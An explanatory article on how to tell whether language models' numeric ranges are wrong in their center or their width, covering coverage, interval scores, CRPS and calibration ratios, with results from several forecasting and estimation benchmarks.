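# Do language models get the width of their numeric ranges right separately from the center?

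## What does it mean for a range to be wrong in its center or in its width?

A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate an unknown number with both a single figure and a range. The range indicates how far to rely on the figure. It can be in the wrong place, and it can be too narrow or too wide for the accuracy of that figure. People who test these ranges mostly count how often the true value falls inside them, which doesn't separate the two errors.

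*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numeric forecasting, quotes a reply in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 forecast that the Montréal metropolitan area would have about 4.76 million people in 2027, with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. The reply attached no probability to the range, so we will assume 90% for illustration.

That 90% would be the range's nominal level, the probability it should have of containing the truth. The two bounds would then normally be quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so 4.52 million would be the 0.05 quantile (the 5th percentile) and 4.96 million the 0.95 quantile, with a 5% chance beyond each bound. The center is the model's own median or best estimate, here 4.76 million. If the model gives no such estimate, the midpoint of the bounds serves as the center. Here that would be 4.74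 million, slightly lower because the range extends a little further below 4.76 million than above it. The width is the upper bound minus the lower, or 440,000 people. Coverage is measured over a set of questions, as the share for which the truth falls inside the range.

Qin and Andriushchenko ask about many kinds of quantities, including numbers of people, ounces of silver and deaths from a plane crash, so the raw widths of the ranges can't be meaningfully compared. When quantities differ greatly in size, the usual remedy is to take logarithms of the bounds first, so that width depends only on their ratio. The upper bound of the Montréal range is about 10% above the lower bound, so on a log scale the range is about as wide as one from 100 to 110.

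Papers also call these ranges prediction intervals, credible intervals or confidence intervals. Strictly, a confidence interval comes from a procedure for analyzing data, and its level is how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true value if repeated on fresh data. A model answering from memory has no such data. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, point out that the "confidence interval" in their prompt is really a credible interval, a summary of subjective belief.

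### What a single miss can show

If the 2027 count is 5.10 million, the range misses. Moving the whole range up by 140,000 people would have included that count, but so would raising only the upper bound by the same amount. The miss doesn't show which correction is better, or whether either is needed, since well-calibrated 90% ranges still miss on one question in ten. A hit is no more informative, because a range from 1 million to 20 million would also have included the count.

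We can still attribute a single miss to the center or the width if we adopt a convention for doing so. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests agents that compute 95% intervals from data files rather than state ranges from memory. It counts a miss as a failure of uncertainty, with an acceptable point estimate, when the estimate's relative error is at most 25%. By that rule, the Montréal miss is a failure of width, because 4.76 million is only about 7% below 5.10 million. But if the model's population forecasts were 7% low for many cities, most people would want to fix the center.

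The opposite label has the same problem. On one of Leban and colleagues' tasks, the true value was 0.42, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 produced estimates of 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three separate runs. They class the misses as shifted points. That is a fair description of either bad run alone, but "scatter" would be a better word for the three runs together, because the estimates don't miss consistently in one direction.

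### Shift, scatter and difficulty

So the two parts can be separated only over many questions. The signed error on each question is the truth minus the center, and the average of these errors is the shift. If the shift is well away from zero, the centers are too low or too high as a group. Subtracting the shift from each error leaves the scatter. Its standard deviation, s, measures how far the centers usually miss after the shift is removed.

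The right width for a range depends on how much the errors scatter, measured by their standard deviation, s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 90% of them lie within 1.645·s of their average, so a 90% range with a well-placed center should extend 1.645·s on either side of it. The width ratio is the width the model stated divided by this correct width. A ratio of 1 means the width is right, while a ratio below 1 means the ranges are too narrow for the accuracy of the centers, which psychologists and economists call overprecision.

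*Belief Bias Identification* (2024) uses a slightly different definition, in which a person is overprecise if the variance of their beliefs is smaller than the variance an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have after seeing the same evidence. That works in an experiment where the evidence is a known set of draws. Nobody can say what an ideal reasoner with GPT-5.1's training would believe about Montréal, so the width ratio has to use the scatter of actual errors instead. It therefore measures how well the width of a model's ranges matches the size of its errors, and a model with very inaccurate centers still gets a perfect 1 if its ranges are correspondingly wide.

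A range's width can be checked on a single question if the event can be rerun many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) freezes a simulated world, such as a city or a strategy game, and reruns it 1,000 times with different random seeds. This gives each question a distribution of true outcomes to compare with the model's quantiles. Some extra width in the model's range would be justified, because the reruns start from the simulator's full state, while the model reads only a written report of that state.

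A model's ranges can be wrong in three ways over a set of questions. The centers can be consistently too high or too low. The ranges can be too wide or too narrow on average for how much the centers' errors vary from question to question. The widths can also fail to follow difficulty, as when a model gives equally wide ranges for questions it can answer accurately and questions it can barely answer.

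Good coverage can hide this last fault. Suppose half the questions are easy, with errors that scatter by 1 unit, and half are hard, with errors that scatter by 3. A model that attaches ±3.85 to every answer covers the truth almost always on the easy half and 80% of the time on the hard half. Its overall coverage matches the stated 90%, but the easy ranges are more than twice as wide as they should be and the hard ones are about a fifth too narrow.

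### Two ways to reach 65%

A numerical example shows how shift and width can be confused. Suppose the truth minus the center is normally distributed with mean b·s and standard deviation s, so that b is the shift in units of s. A positive b means that the centers are too low on average. Suppose also that the model's stated range extends 1.645·k·s on either side of its center, where k is the width ratio. When b = 0 and k = 1, the center and width are both right, and the range contains the truth 90% of the time.

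The range contains the truth when the error lies between −1.645·k·s and +1.645·k·s. Subtract the mean b·s and divide by s, and the condition becomes that a standard normal variable lies between −1.645k − b and 1.645k − b. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that such a variable falls below x:

coverage = Φ(1.645k − b) − Φ(−1.645k − b)

With b = 0 and k = 1, this gives 90%. Now suppose a tester finds coverage of 65%, close to the 63% that Epstein and colleagues measured for the nominal 90% ranges of one small OpenAI model.

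One explanation is pure overprecision. The centers are right on average, but the ranges are a little over half as wide as they should be. With b = 0 and k = 0.57, the formula gives Φ(0.94) − Φ(−0.94), which is 65%. The other explanation is bias in the centers. With k = 1 and b = 1.25, the formula gives Φ(0.395) − Φ(−2.895), which is also 65%. In this case the ranges are exactly the right width for the scatter, but the centers are too low by 1.25 standard deviations on average.

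For Montréal, the range extends about 220,000 people on either side of its middle, which is the right width if forecasts of this kind scatter by about 134,000. Coverage would drop to 65% if they scattered by 235,000 instead. It would also drop to 65% if they scattered by 134,000 but were 167,000 too low on average.

A shift combined with a wrong width can also give 65% coverage. A shift of 0.5 needs a width ratio of 0.64, and a shift of 1 needs 0.86. With a shift of 2, coverage is 65% even though the ranges are 45% too wide. Low coverage alone therefore doesn't show that the ranges are too narrow. Lee and colleagues note that low coverage in their own results "can reflect location error as well as insufficient width". Qin and Andriushchenko conclude from the coverage shortfall in all eleven models they tested that the intervals are too narrow. Coverage alone doesn't support that conclusion,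 though they also observe that some models write wide ranges that still miss.

Errors in width and center need different corrections. Multiplying the widths by 1.75 corrects the model with k = 0.57. Raising the centers by 1.25 standard deviations corrects the shifted model without widening its ranges. Making those ranges 54% wider would also bring coverage to 90%, but they would still be in the wrong place and would be wider than the model's scatter requires.

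For other nominal levels, only the constant changes, to 1.960 for 95% and 2.576 for 99%. The same coverage implies a larger error at a higher nominal level. At a nominal 99%, coverage of 65% implies a width ratio of 0.36, or a shift of 2.19 if the width is correct.

The formula assumes normal errors, but a model's errors on unfamiliar quantities can include a few very large ones, such as an answer in thousands when the question called for millions. A handful of these inflate s and can make ranges look too narrow even if those ranges suit nearly all the other questions.

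The distinction between shift and scatter also depends on which questions are averaged together. Suppose a model's centers are too low by 1.25 standard deviations on health questions and too high by the same amount on finance questions, with correct widths on both. If an analyst pools equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the standard deviation of the errors is 1.6 times as large as within each topic, so the width ratio is 0.62. The analyst would report overprecision and no shift, but would find two shifts and no overprecision after separating the topics. Both calculations are correct, but only the second reveals that moving the centers would help. If each group contains only one question, every error is a shift and the distinction disappears, as in the Montréal problem.

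A shift can also be due to chance. The questions in *QuantSightBench* all resolve between September 2025 and January 2026, so one surprise in those months, such as a jump in metal prices, could push many errors in the same direction even if the model has no lasting bias.

### Where the numbers come from

Researchers obtain ranges from language models in several ways, and the method affects which parts they can check afterwards.

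The simplest way to get a range from a model is to ask for the bounds. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) ask for three numbers, "value, lower, upper", so each range comes with a center. Epstein and colleagues ask for two whole numbers, L and U, for a range from 10^L to 10^U. This suits their questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, but it gives no center other than the midpoint, and the width can change only by whole factors of ten.

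Another way is to ask for several quantiles. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ask for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles in *Is Capability a Liability?*. The 50th is the center, and the 10th and 90th bound an 80% range. Each end of the range can then be wrong on its own, which a symmetric formula like the one above doesn't allow for.

A model can also name a distribution and give its parameters, from which a 90% range can be calculated. In *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), models choose among a normal, a lognormal and a beta distribution. This format can cause errors of its own. The parameter μ of a lognormal distribution is the logarithm of the median, and the prompt includes a warning that writing μ = 30 for a price of 30 dollars puts the median at about 10 trillion dollars. The center would then be wrong even if the model knew the price. To keep the range from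 being too wide, the prompt also instructs the model to express uncertainty only about the population figure, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes, and to leave out the variation between individuals, which is far larger.

The remaining methods don't require the model to state a range. One is to ask the same question many times and look at how the answers vary. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) sample 100 continuations of a series of numbers from a model and compute the median and other quantiles.

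The other is to read the probabilities that the model computes for each token, the small piece of text, sometimes a single digit, that it produces at each step. The pseudocode in *LLM Processes* (2024) rules out tokens that cannot form part of a number, adds up the log-probabilities of the digits, and corrects for the number of decimal places, since a number with more decimals covers a narrower interval. Epstein and colleagues use a shortcut for whole-number answers. They collect the most probable integers until their combined probability passes the nominal level, then take the smallest and largest as the bounds.

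In principle, all these methods apply to both base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has also been through post-training, which usually includes fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings of answers to train the model further.

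A model's stated spread is the width of the range or distribution it writes down. Its sampled spread is how much its answers vary when someone asks the same question many times. The two can differ. A model that replied "4.76 million" a hundred times would have a sampled spread of zero, whatever range it put next to the figure. A model whose center moves by half a million from one run to the next, with a range of ±100,000 each time, gives ranges that contradict each other. Epstein and colleagues argue that a stated range should include this variation between runs. Otherwise, one could always defend a narrow range as the model's honest belief in that run.

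## Which measures keep center and width apart?

The interval score, or Winkler score, grades a range with one number. It is the width of the range plus a penalty if the truth falls outside. For a range with nominal level 1 − α:

interval score = width + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearer bound, if the range misses)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses adds 20 points.

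If a model gives a 90% range of 40 to 60 and the truth is 65, the width adds 20 and the miss adds 20 × 5 = 100, for a score of 120. A wider range of 30 to 70 would have scored 40, and moving the original range to 50 to 70 would have scored 20. Moving the range scores better than widening it here only because the truth is 65. If the truth were 35, the moved range would score 320 and the wider one would still score 40. Scores therefore mean little until they are averaged over many questions, and even the average doesn't show whether a model's ranges are badly centered or the wrong width.

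### What an average score hides

The interval score is a sum of two penalties, one for each bound. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, write it in terms of the pinball loss, which grades a single quantile. For a stated quantile q at level τ, the loss is τ·(truth − q) when the truth is above q and (1 − τ)·(q − truth) when it is below. For the upper bound of a 90% range, τ is 0.95, so a unit of error adds 19 times as much loss when the truth is above the bound as when it is below. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected loss by stating the value that the truth has a 95% chance of falling below. In the example, the upper bound of 60 has a loss of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 and the lower bound of 40 has a loss of 0.05 × 25 = 1.25. Multiplying the sum by 20 gives 120 again.

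The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole distribution. It is twice the pinball loss, averaged over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. It also equals the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the true value, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes an approximation for forecasters who supply only a median and several ranges. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths, asked for ranges at eleven levels.

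The CRPS penalizes a misplaced center much more than a width that is too narrow, while the interval score penalizes both about equally. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A correct forecast distribution then has an expected CRPS of 0.564. Halving its spread raises the CRPS to 0.610 (8% worse), while moving its center by 1 raises it to 0.835 (48% worse). These increases follow from a formula for normal distributions that *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) derives for the distance underlying the CRPS. The expected 90% interval score rises from 4.1 to 6.3 when the spread is halved and to 6.4 when the center is shifted.

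The difference comes from which quantiles each score uses. A shift of 1 moves every quantile by 1. Halving the spread moves the 95th percentile by 0.82 but leaves the median unchanged and barely moves the quantiles near it. The CRPS averages over all quantiles, including the many near the middle, whereas the 90% interval score uses only the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The size of the faults also affects how evenly the interval score penalizes them. The previous section described two models with 65% coverage, one with ranges 0.57 times the right width and one with centers 1.25 standard deviations too low. Their expected interval scores are 5.6 and 7.9, so at equal coverage the interval score also favors the overprecise model. The gap in CRPS is still proportionally much larger, since the narrow ranges add 0.03 to the ideal 0.564 and the shift adds 0.41. Someone using CRPS to compare versions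 of a model could easily miss a large change in range width.

Bracher and colleagues give an example in which a score of this type gives a better result to the narrower of two forecasts after a bad miss. One forecast of daily hospital demand has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the count turns out to be 190, the approximate CRPS (lower is better) is 104 for the first and 88 for the second, because the second forecast's quantiles are closer to 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, is better for the first forecast because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability.

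Both the interval score and the CRPS also reward smaller errors. If a model's errors and widths both shrink by half, its coverage stays the same and its scores halve (lower is better). Suppose one model's errors scatter by 1 and its ranges have the right width. Another model's errors scatter by 0.6, but its ranges are half as wide as they should be. The second model gets the better interval score, 3.8 against 4.1, even though its 90% ranges contain the truth only 59% of the time. This ranking is sensible for choosing the most useful ranges, but misleading for judging which model's widths better match its errors.

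### Measures of the center

The mean signed error measures shift directly. Its standard error is the scatter divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 100 independent questions, a shift has to be about a fifth of the scatter to be distinguishable from chance.

A few very large errors can dominate that mean, so the share of true values above the stated median is a useful second check. It should be 50%, though with 100 questions it will usually fall anywhere between 40% and 60% by chance. If the centers are too low by one standard deviation, the share is 84%.

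When a model has stated only a lower and an upper bound, a tester can count the misses on each side. Allen and colleagues' definition of a calibrated range requires 5% of true values to fall below a 90% range and 5% above it. In the normal example, ranges half as wide as they should be miss 21% of the time on each side. With the right width and centers too low by 1, about 26% of true values fall above the range and fewer than 1% below. One-sided misses don't prove that the center is wrong, because they also occur when the median is right and only the upper bound is too low. This is one reason to ask for the median as well.

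More quantiles make it easier to tell errors in width from errors in center. If a model states its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, these divide the number line into four parts, each of which should contain a quarter of the true values. With half the correct spread, the shares from lowest to highest are 37%, 13%, 13% and 37%. With the right spread but centers one standard deviation too low, they are 5%, 11%, 21% and 63%. Too many true values in both outer parts therefore points to narrow ranges, while too many in only one points to a shifted center. Merrill and colleagues use a format with five stated percentiles, which allows this test.

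Some errors in the center also can't be identified with any of these measures. Allen and colleagues simulated 1,000 questions on which the truth follows a normal distribution around a value μ, which changes from question to question. An ideal forecaster knows μ and centers its range there. Another centers its range 1 unit above or below μ at random, and a third centers its range on −μ. All three give 90% ranges with a width of 3.29. Their coverage was 88%, 73% and 56%, respectively, and their average interval scores were 4.23, 6.55 and 14.55.

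The expected mean signed error is zero for all three forecasters, because the wrong centers are too high as often as they are too low. A tester would therefore report no shift and calculate width ratios of 0.71 and 0.45 for the two bad forecasters. Widening the third forecaster's ranges would restore coverage, but reversing the sign of its centers would make far more sense. A regression of the truth on the center reveals the faulty centers, with a slope of 1 for the ideal forecaster, 0.5 for the one with random displacements and −1 for the one with the wrong sign.

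Resin and colleagues found something similar when they compared 29 climate models with observed summer temperature extremes in Europe. Most models were consistently too warm or consistently too cold. But one, HadGEM2-ES, had upward and downward shifts of similar size in different parts of the map. The opposite shifts on health and finance questions in the previous section would cancel out in the same way.

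### Measures of the width

To check the width, a tester can divide each error by the standard deviation implied by the model's range, so that the units cancel. If the model's belief is roughly normal, a 90% range implies a standard deviation of its width divided by 3.29. Once the shift is removed, the resulting ratios should have a standard deviation of 1. If every range is half as wide as it should be, their standard deviation is 2.

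Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, use a simpler version for human judges. They divide the error, measured from the midpoint, by the full width of the range, so a range contains the truth exactly when this ratio is between −0.5 and 0.5. The sign shows which side of the midpoint the truth was on, and the absolute value shows how large the error was relative to the precision the person claimed.

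They asked three groups of students 42 general knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group gave 95% ranges, another gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, and the third chose among scales of different coarseness, such as decades or centuries. The 95% ranges contained the truth only 43% of the time. The median absolute ratio of error to range width, averaged over that group, was 1.08, so a typical error was slightly larger than the whole range. The median would be 0.17 for calibrated 95% ranges with normal errors, so by that comparison the ranges were about six times too narrow.

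Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much wider each person's ranges would have to be to contain 95% of the true values, and the median factor was 17. The difference between six and 17 comes from extreme errors. In 5.5% of cases, the error was more than ten times the width of the range. These cases determine how much widening 95% coverage requires, while the median ratio describes ordinary answers. Language models make extreme errors too, so it helps to report both figures.

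The ratio measures narrowness but doesn't explain it. Yaniv and Foster suspect that people deliberately give up some accuracy to be informative. In one of their earlier experiments, 90% of respondents judged 140–150 a better estimate of the number of United Nations members than 50–300, even though they knew the answer was 159. The students asked for 95% ranges also didn't give significantly wider ranges than the other two groups did, whose instructions mentioned no probability.

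### How Soll and Klayman separated narrow ranges from erratic ones

Coverage can be low even when the average width is right, if the widths vary at random. Suppose a random half of a model's 90% ranges are half the correct width and the rest are 1.5 times the correct width. The narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, so overall coverage is 79% even though the average width is correct. Widening a range can raise its coverage by at most 10 points, from 90% to 100%, which can't offset the 31 points lost by halving the width.

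The same problem affects the errors divided by stated spread. In this example their standard deviation is about 1.5 instead of 1, because some ranges are too narrow and dividing by them inflates the results. A tester would wrongly conclude that the ranges are too narrow by about a third on average.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, dealt with this by averaging before dividing. For each range, they calculated how large an error the person should have expected, given the range and its stated probability. They averaged these expected errors over a set of questions and divided by the person's actual average absolute error. As with the width ratio, a result below 1 means the ranges are too narrow.

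If a person's belief is normally distributed, a 90% range of 40 to 60 extends 10 on either side of its center, which implies a standard deviation of 10/1.645 = 6.1. The average absolute error of a normal distribution is 0.80 times its standard deviation, so this person expects to be wrong by about 4.9. If their actual errors average 12, the ratio of expected to actual error is 0.40, and the range should have extended about 25 on either side. Random variation in widths doesn't reduce the ratio, because the ranges that are too wide offset the ones that are too narrow. The model in the example above, with 79% coverage, would get a ratio of exactly 1.

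Soll and Klayman found that erratic widths accounted for some of the overconfidence in their data, but the main cause was ranges that were systematically too narrow. Some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors were normal and the ranges had no other fault, that would reduce the coverage of 90% ranges to 49%. The size of the problem varied greatly with how they asked for the ranges, and also differed by subject area and between men and women.

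Their ratio answers an objection that others still raise. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, which proposes another measure of miscalibration, cites research showing that differences in knowledge plus random error in predictions can easily produce the standard findings of overconfidence. That could explain low coverage, but random variation in widths is much less able to explain a ratio of averages far below 1. A few extreme errors, or the way the tester converts ranges into expected errors, can still produce such a ratio.

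However, the ratio doesn't separate width from shift by itself, because the actual errors include any shift. A model with the right width but centers one standard deviation too low gets a ratio of 0.68. To isolate the width, a tester has to subtract the average signed error from each signed error before taking absolute values. This gives the width ratio defined in the previous section, but with average absolute errors in place of standard deviations, which makes it less sensitive to a few huge misses.

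### Do the widths follow difficulty?

The average width can be right even when the individual widths are unrelated to the size of the errors. The usual check is a rank correlation between width and absolute error, which is high if the questions with the widest ranges also have the largest errors. Multiplying all the widths by the same positive number doesn't change their ranks, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the ranges are too narrow overall.

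Even perfect widths don't give a correlation near 1, because the answer to a hard question is sometimes close to the truth by luck. In the previous section's example, errors scatter by 1 on half the questions and by 3 on the other half. A model that gave exactly the right width to each question would have a rank correlation of only 0.51. A tester who found 0.4 on such a set might call the widths weakly informative when they are close to the best possible.

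Another check is to group the ranges by width and compare coverage between the groups. Yaniv and Foster did this with the students who chose among scales. Ranges on the coarsest scale always included the truth, and coverage on each of the other scales was between 37% and 56%. If the students had used one scale for every question, coverage on those other scales would have ranged from 5% for the finest to 67% for the coarsest. The students had evidently used coarser scales when they knew less, even though their ranges were too narrow for 95% coverage.

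### Splitting the score into parts

The interval score is more informative when a tester also reports its components. Bracher and colleagues recommend plotting the average width, the penalty for true values above the ranges and the penalty for true values below them. In the normal example, the correct 90% range has an expected score of 3.29 for width plus 0.42 for misses on each side. Halving the width changes these to 1.64 and 2.31. If the centers are instead too low by 1, the width component stays at 3.29, but the penalty is 3.13 for true values above the range and 0.03 for those below. The two faulty models have almost the same total score, but their components are clearly different.

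The width component of the score is the width that the model stated. For a 90% range, a width of 1.64 would be right if the model's errors were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalties show whether the width is too small. When errors are normal, penalties make up 20% of the expected score for correct 90% ranges and 74% for ranges half as wide.

Allen and colleagues split the score differently, into uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration. Uncertainty is the score of a single fixed range taken from the distribution of all the truths. Discrimination is how much the model's ranges would improve on that score if they were recalibrated. Miscalibration is how much worse the model's original ranges score than the recalibrated ones. The method estimates the recalibrated ranges from the data, assuming that higher bounds go with higher truths. It typically needs at least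 500 questions.

The miscalibration term is a stricter test than coverage. Allen and colleagues tried eight statistical methods for producing 90% ranges on three standard datasets. All eight had roughly the right coverage, though each had some miscalibration. But the term combines errors of center and width, so it doesn't measure them separately.

Resin and colleagues separate center from width by comparing the forecast distribution with a distribution of actual outcomes. Suppose the forecast's 90% range is 40 to 60, while 90% of the outcomes lie between 45 and 75. The lower bounds differ by 5 and the upper bounds by 15, for a total of 20. Moving the forecast range up by 5 would put it inside the outcome range. This shift counts once for each bound, so it accounts for 10 of the 20. The remaining 10 is the difference in width. Repeating the comparison at every level from 0 to 100% and averaging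 the results gives the shift and dispersion parts of the total distance between the two distributions.

The method can't detect overprecision from a single question with one outcome. One outcome has no spread, so no forecast can be narrower than it, and the "too narrow" part is always zero. The simulated worlds of Lee and colleagues avoid this because each question has 1,000 outcomes. For ordinary questions, a tester would have to pool many errors on a common scale. When Resin and colleagues applied the decomposition to the climate models, they found that the forecasts were more spread out than the observations. But they describe the dispersion parts as "largely negligible" under the distance behind the CRPS, which agrees with the small penalty for a wrong spread in the normal example.

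### Ways to get the wrong answer

The midpoint of a range misstates the center when the range is skewed. Suppose a model gives a 90% range of 10 to 1,000 and its median estimate is 100. The midpoint is 505. Over many such questions, a tester who used midpoints would report that the model's centers are far too high. The midpoint on a log scale is 100, but it matches the median only if the range is symmetric on that scale, so it is safer to ask the model for its median.

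Even a stated best estimate can mislead, because it may be a mean instead of a median. If the belief in this example is lognormal, its mean is about 266. If a perfectly calibrated model reported the means of such beliefs, its estimates would be too high on three questions out of four.

Pooling raw widths across quantities of different sizes distorts correlations as well as averages. Someone who attached ±10% to every answer would give a range almost 6,000 feet wide for the height of Everest and about 39 wide for the number of United Nations members. The errors would usually be larger for Everest too, because the number is larger. Widths and errors would then be strongly correlated even if the person had no idea which questions were hard.

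For positive quantities, it is better to take the logarithms of the bounds, the center and the truth first, and then calculate widths and errors from those. Taking the logarithm of a width calculated from the raw bounds doesn't remove the effect of the units, since a range of 6,000 is still larger than one of 30. Yaniv and Foster correlated the logarithms of width and absolute error across questions in different units and found an average correlation of 0.76 for the 95% ranges, some of which could be due to the units. Their comparison of coverage between coarse and fine scales is stronger evidence, because each question had its own set of scales.

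Dividing both the width and the error by the truth also removes the units, but it can create a spurious correlation between them. A model might answer every question with 100 and a range of 80 to 120. If the truth is 20, the width is 2 times the truth and the error is 4 times the truth. If the truth is 200, the width is 0.2 times the truth and the error is 0.5 times the truth. The relative width rises with the relative error, even though the range never changed, because dividing by a smaller truth makes both figures larger.

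The last mistake is to sort the questions by their true answers and look for bias within each group. Any uncertain forecaster will seem biased, even a perfect one. In the simulation by Allen and colleagues, half of the variation in the truth is predictable, and the ideal forecaster predicts all of that half. When the truth is 2, the unpredictable part is usually high, so the ideal forecaster's center averages only 1, and for the same reason it averages −1 when the truth is −2. The forecaster therefore appears to underestimate high values and overestimate low ones. Its 90% ranges contain the truth only 82% of the time when the truth is 2 and 58% when it is 3.

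None of this is a fault in the forecaster, because nobody could have known in advance which truths would be extreme. If a tester instead selects the questions on which this forecaster's center was 2, the truths average 2 and the ranges contain 90% of them. Testers should therefore group questions by something available before the true answer is known, such as the topic or the model's own estimate. The same caution applies to questions chosen because their outcomes were surprising.

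The table gives the expected value of each measure for 90% ranges, or for the matching normal forecast, when errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Measure | Correct | Half the right width | Centers too low by 1 | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 59% | 74% | Either fault |
| Interval score | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 | Either fault, and poor knowledge |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.835 | Mainly shift and poor knowledge |
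| Mean signed error | 0 | 0 | 1 | Shift in a consistent direction |
| Misses below / above | 5% / 5% | 21% / 21% | under 1% / 26% | Narrow ranges if even, shift or one bad bound if not |
| Truths in each stated quartile | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 37, 13, 13, 37% | 5, 11, 21, 63% | Narrowness at both ends, shift at one |
| Standard deviation of error over stated spread | 1 | 2 | 1 | Narrow or erratic widths |
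| Yaniv and Foster's ratio, median absolute value | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.32 | Either fault, with little effect from wild errors |
| Soll and Klayman's ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | Narrowness, once the shift is subtracted |
| Rank correlation of width with error | varies | unchanged | varies | Whether widths follow difficulty |

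## Do stated ranges contain the truth as often as promised, and widen when they should?

When Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 forecasting questions, no model's ranges contained the truth 90% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 were the lowest, with 62.7% and 61.5%.

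They generated the questions automatically from news articles and kept only those with a numeric answer that depended on uncertain events, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance or technology, and the rest range from politics to sport. They used only models whose documented knowledge ended before September 2025, when the first answers became known. In the main test, a model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. In other versions, it could not search and saw either the question alone or the question with some background.

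With 1,000 independent questions, a coverage figure near 79% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so chance doesn't explain a shortfall of 11 points. Grok 4's lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

If errors are normal, the coverage formula gives two simple explanations for Gemini's 79.1%. Its centers could be right on average and its ranges only 0.76 times as wide as they should be, or its widths could be right and its centers off in one direction by 0.8 standard deviations of its errors. For DeepSeek's 61.5%, the ranges would be 0.53 times as wide as they should be, or the centers would be off by 1.35 standard deviations.

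A shift that large seems unlikely across quantities as varied as silver supplies and crash deaths, since nothing obvious would push them all in the same direction. But smaller shifts that differ between topics would partly cancel out and look like narrow ranges. The signed errors of the medians for each topic would help to distinguish the two. These could be calculated because the prompt asks for a median, but Qin and Andriushchenko report coverage, interval scores and the error of the midpoint instead.

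### Wide ranges that still miss

Qin and Andriushchenko also calculate the interval score on a log scale to distinguish models whose ranges are narrow and miss from models whose ranges are wide and still miss. Their example of a model with wide ranges that still miss is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 68.0% coverage and a relatively high (bad) score. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4 with almost the same coverage, 74.6% against 75.3%.

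A high interval score can come from wide ranges or from distant misses, so Sonnet's score doesn't show that its ranges are wide. If they are wide and still miss, its main problem is the accuracy of its centers. In the version with background but no search, at a medium reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.5 had 71% coverage and a score of 8.12, compared with 70% and 7.05 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the score uses natural logarithms, Sonnet's extra 1.07 points could mean that the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound was typically 2.9 times as large as for Opus, or that the two models' ranges were equally wide and Sonnet's misses were about 20% further from the nearer bound.

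A few answers could account for the whole difference. A range that misses by a factor of 1,000, perhaps because of a mistake over units, adds 138 points to the score for that question. Eight such answers among 1,000 would raise the average score by 1.1 points. Reporting the average log width separately would show how much of the difference comes from width.

### Other questions and newer models

Coverage was far lower when Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models for 95% ranges on population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so they weren't much older than those in the forecasting test.

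Even the best of these figures, 44%, implies a width ratio of 0.30 if the centers are right on average, or a shift of 2.1 standard deviations if the widths are right. For 9%, the width ratio is 0.06 and the shift is 3.3 standard deviations, large enough to put nearly all the misses on the same side.

The questions were hard because Hobor and colleagues calculated the answers from raw survey data and chose statistics that don't appear in published sources, and the models couldn't search the web in the main experiment. The wording may also have narrowed the ranges. The example question asks for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey percentage usually describes the error from sampling a limited number of people. If a survey of 1,000 people finds that 20% have some trait, that interval is about ±2.5 points. A model that gave such an interval would be answering a reasonable reading of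 the question, but the range would leave out the model's own uncertainty about the 20%.

Leban and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on ranges that the models computed from data. Each agent received a story, such as one about farmers and irrigation, with a table of synthetic data, and had to estimate a causal effect and give a 95% range. Over twelve models and three runs of two exams, the ranges contained the true effect 39% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's did so 46% of the time.

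These results are weaker evidence about a model's judgment of its own uncertainty than the forecasting results are, because almost all the agents used a textbook formula or a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the rows and reports how much it varies. Both methods measure the chance variation in a sample but miss any error that all the resamples share, such as a poor correction for noisy measurements. The agents could have widened their ranges to allow for such errors, but evidently most didn't widen them enough.

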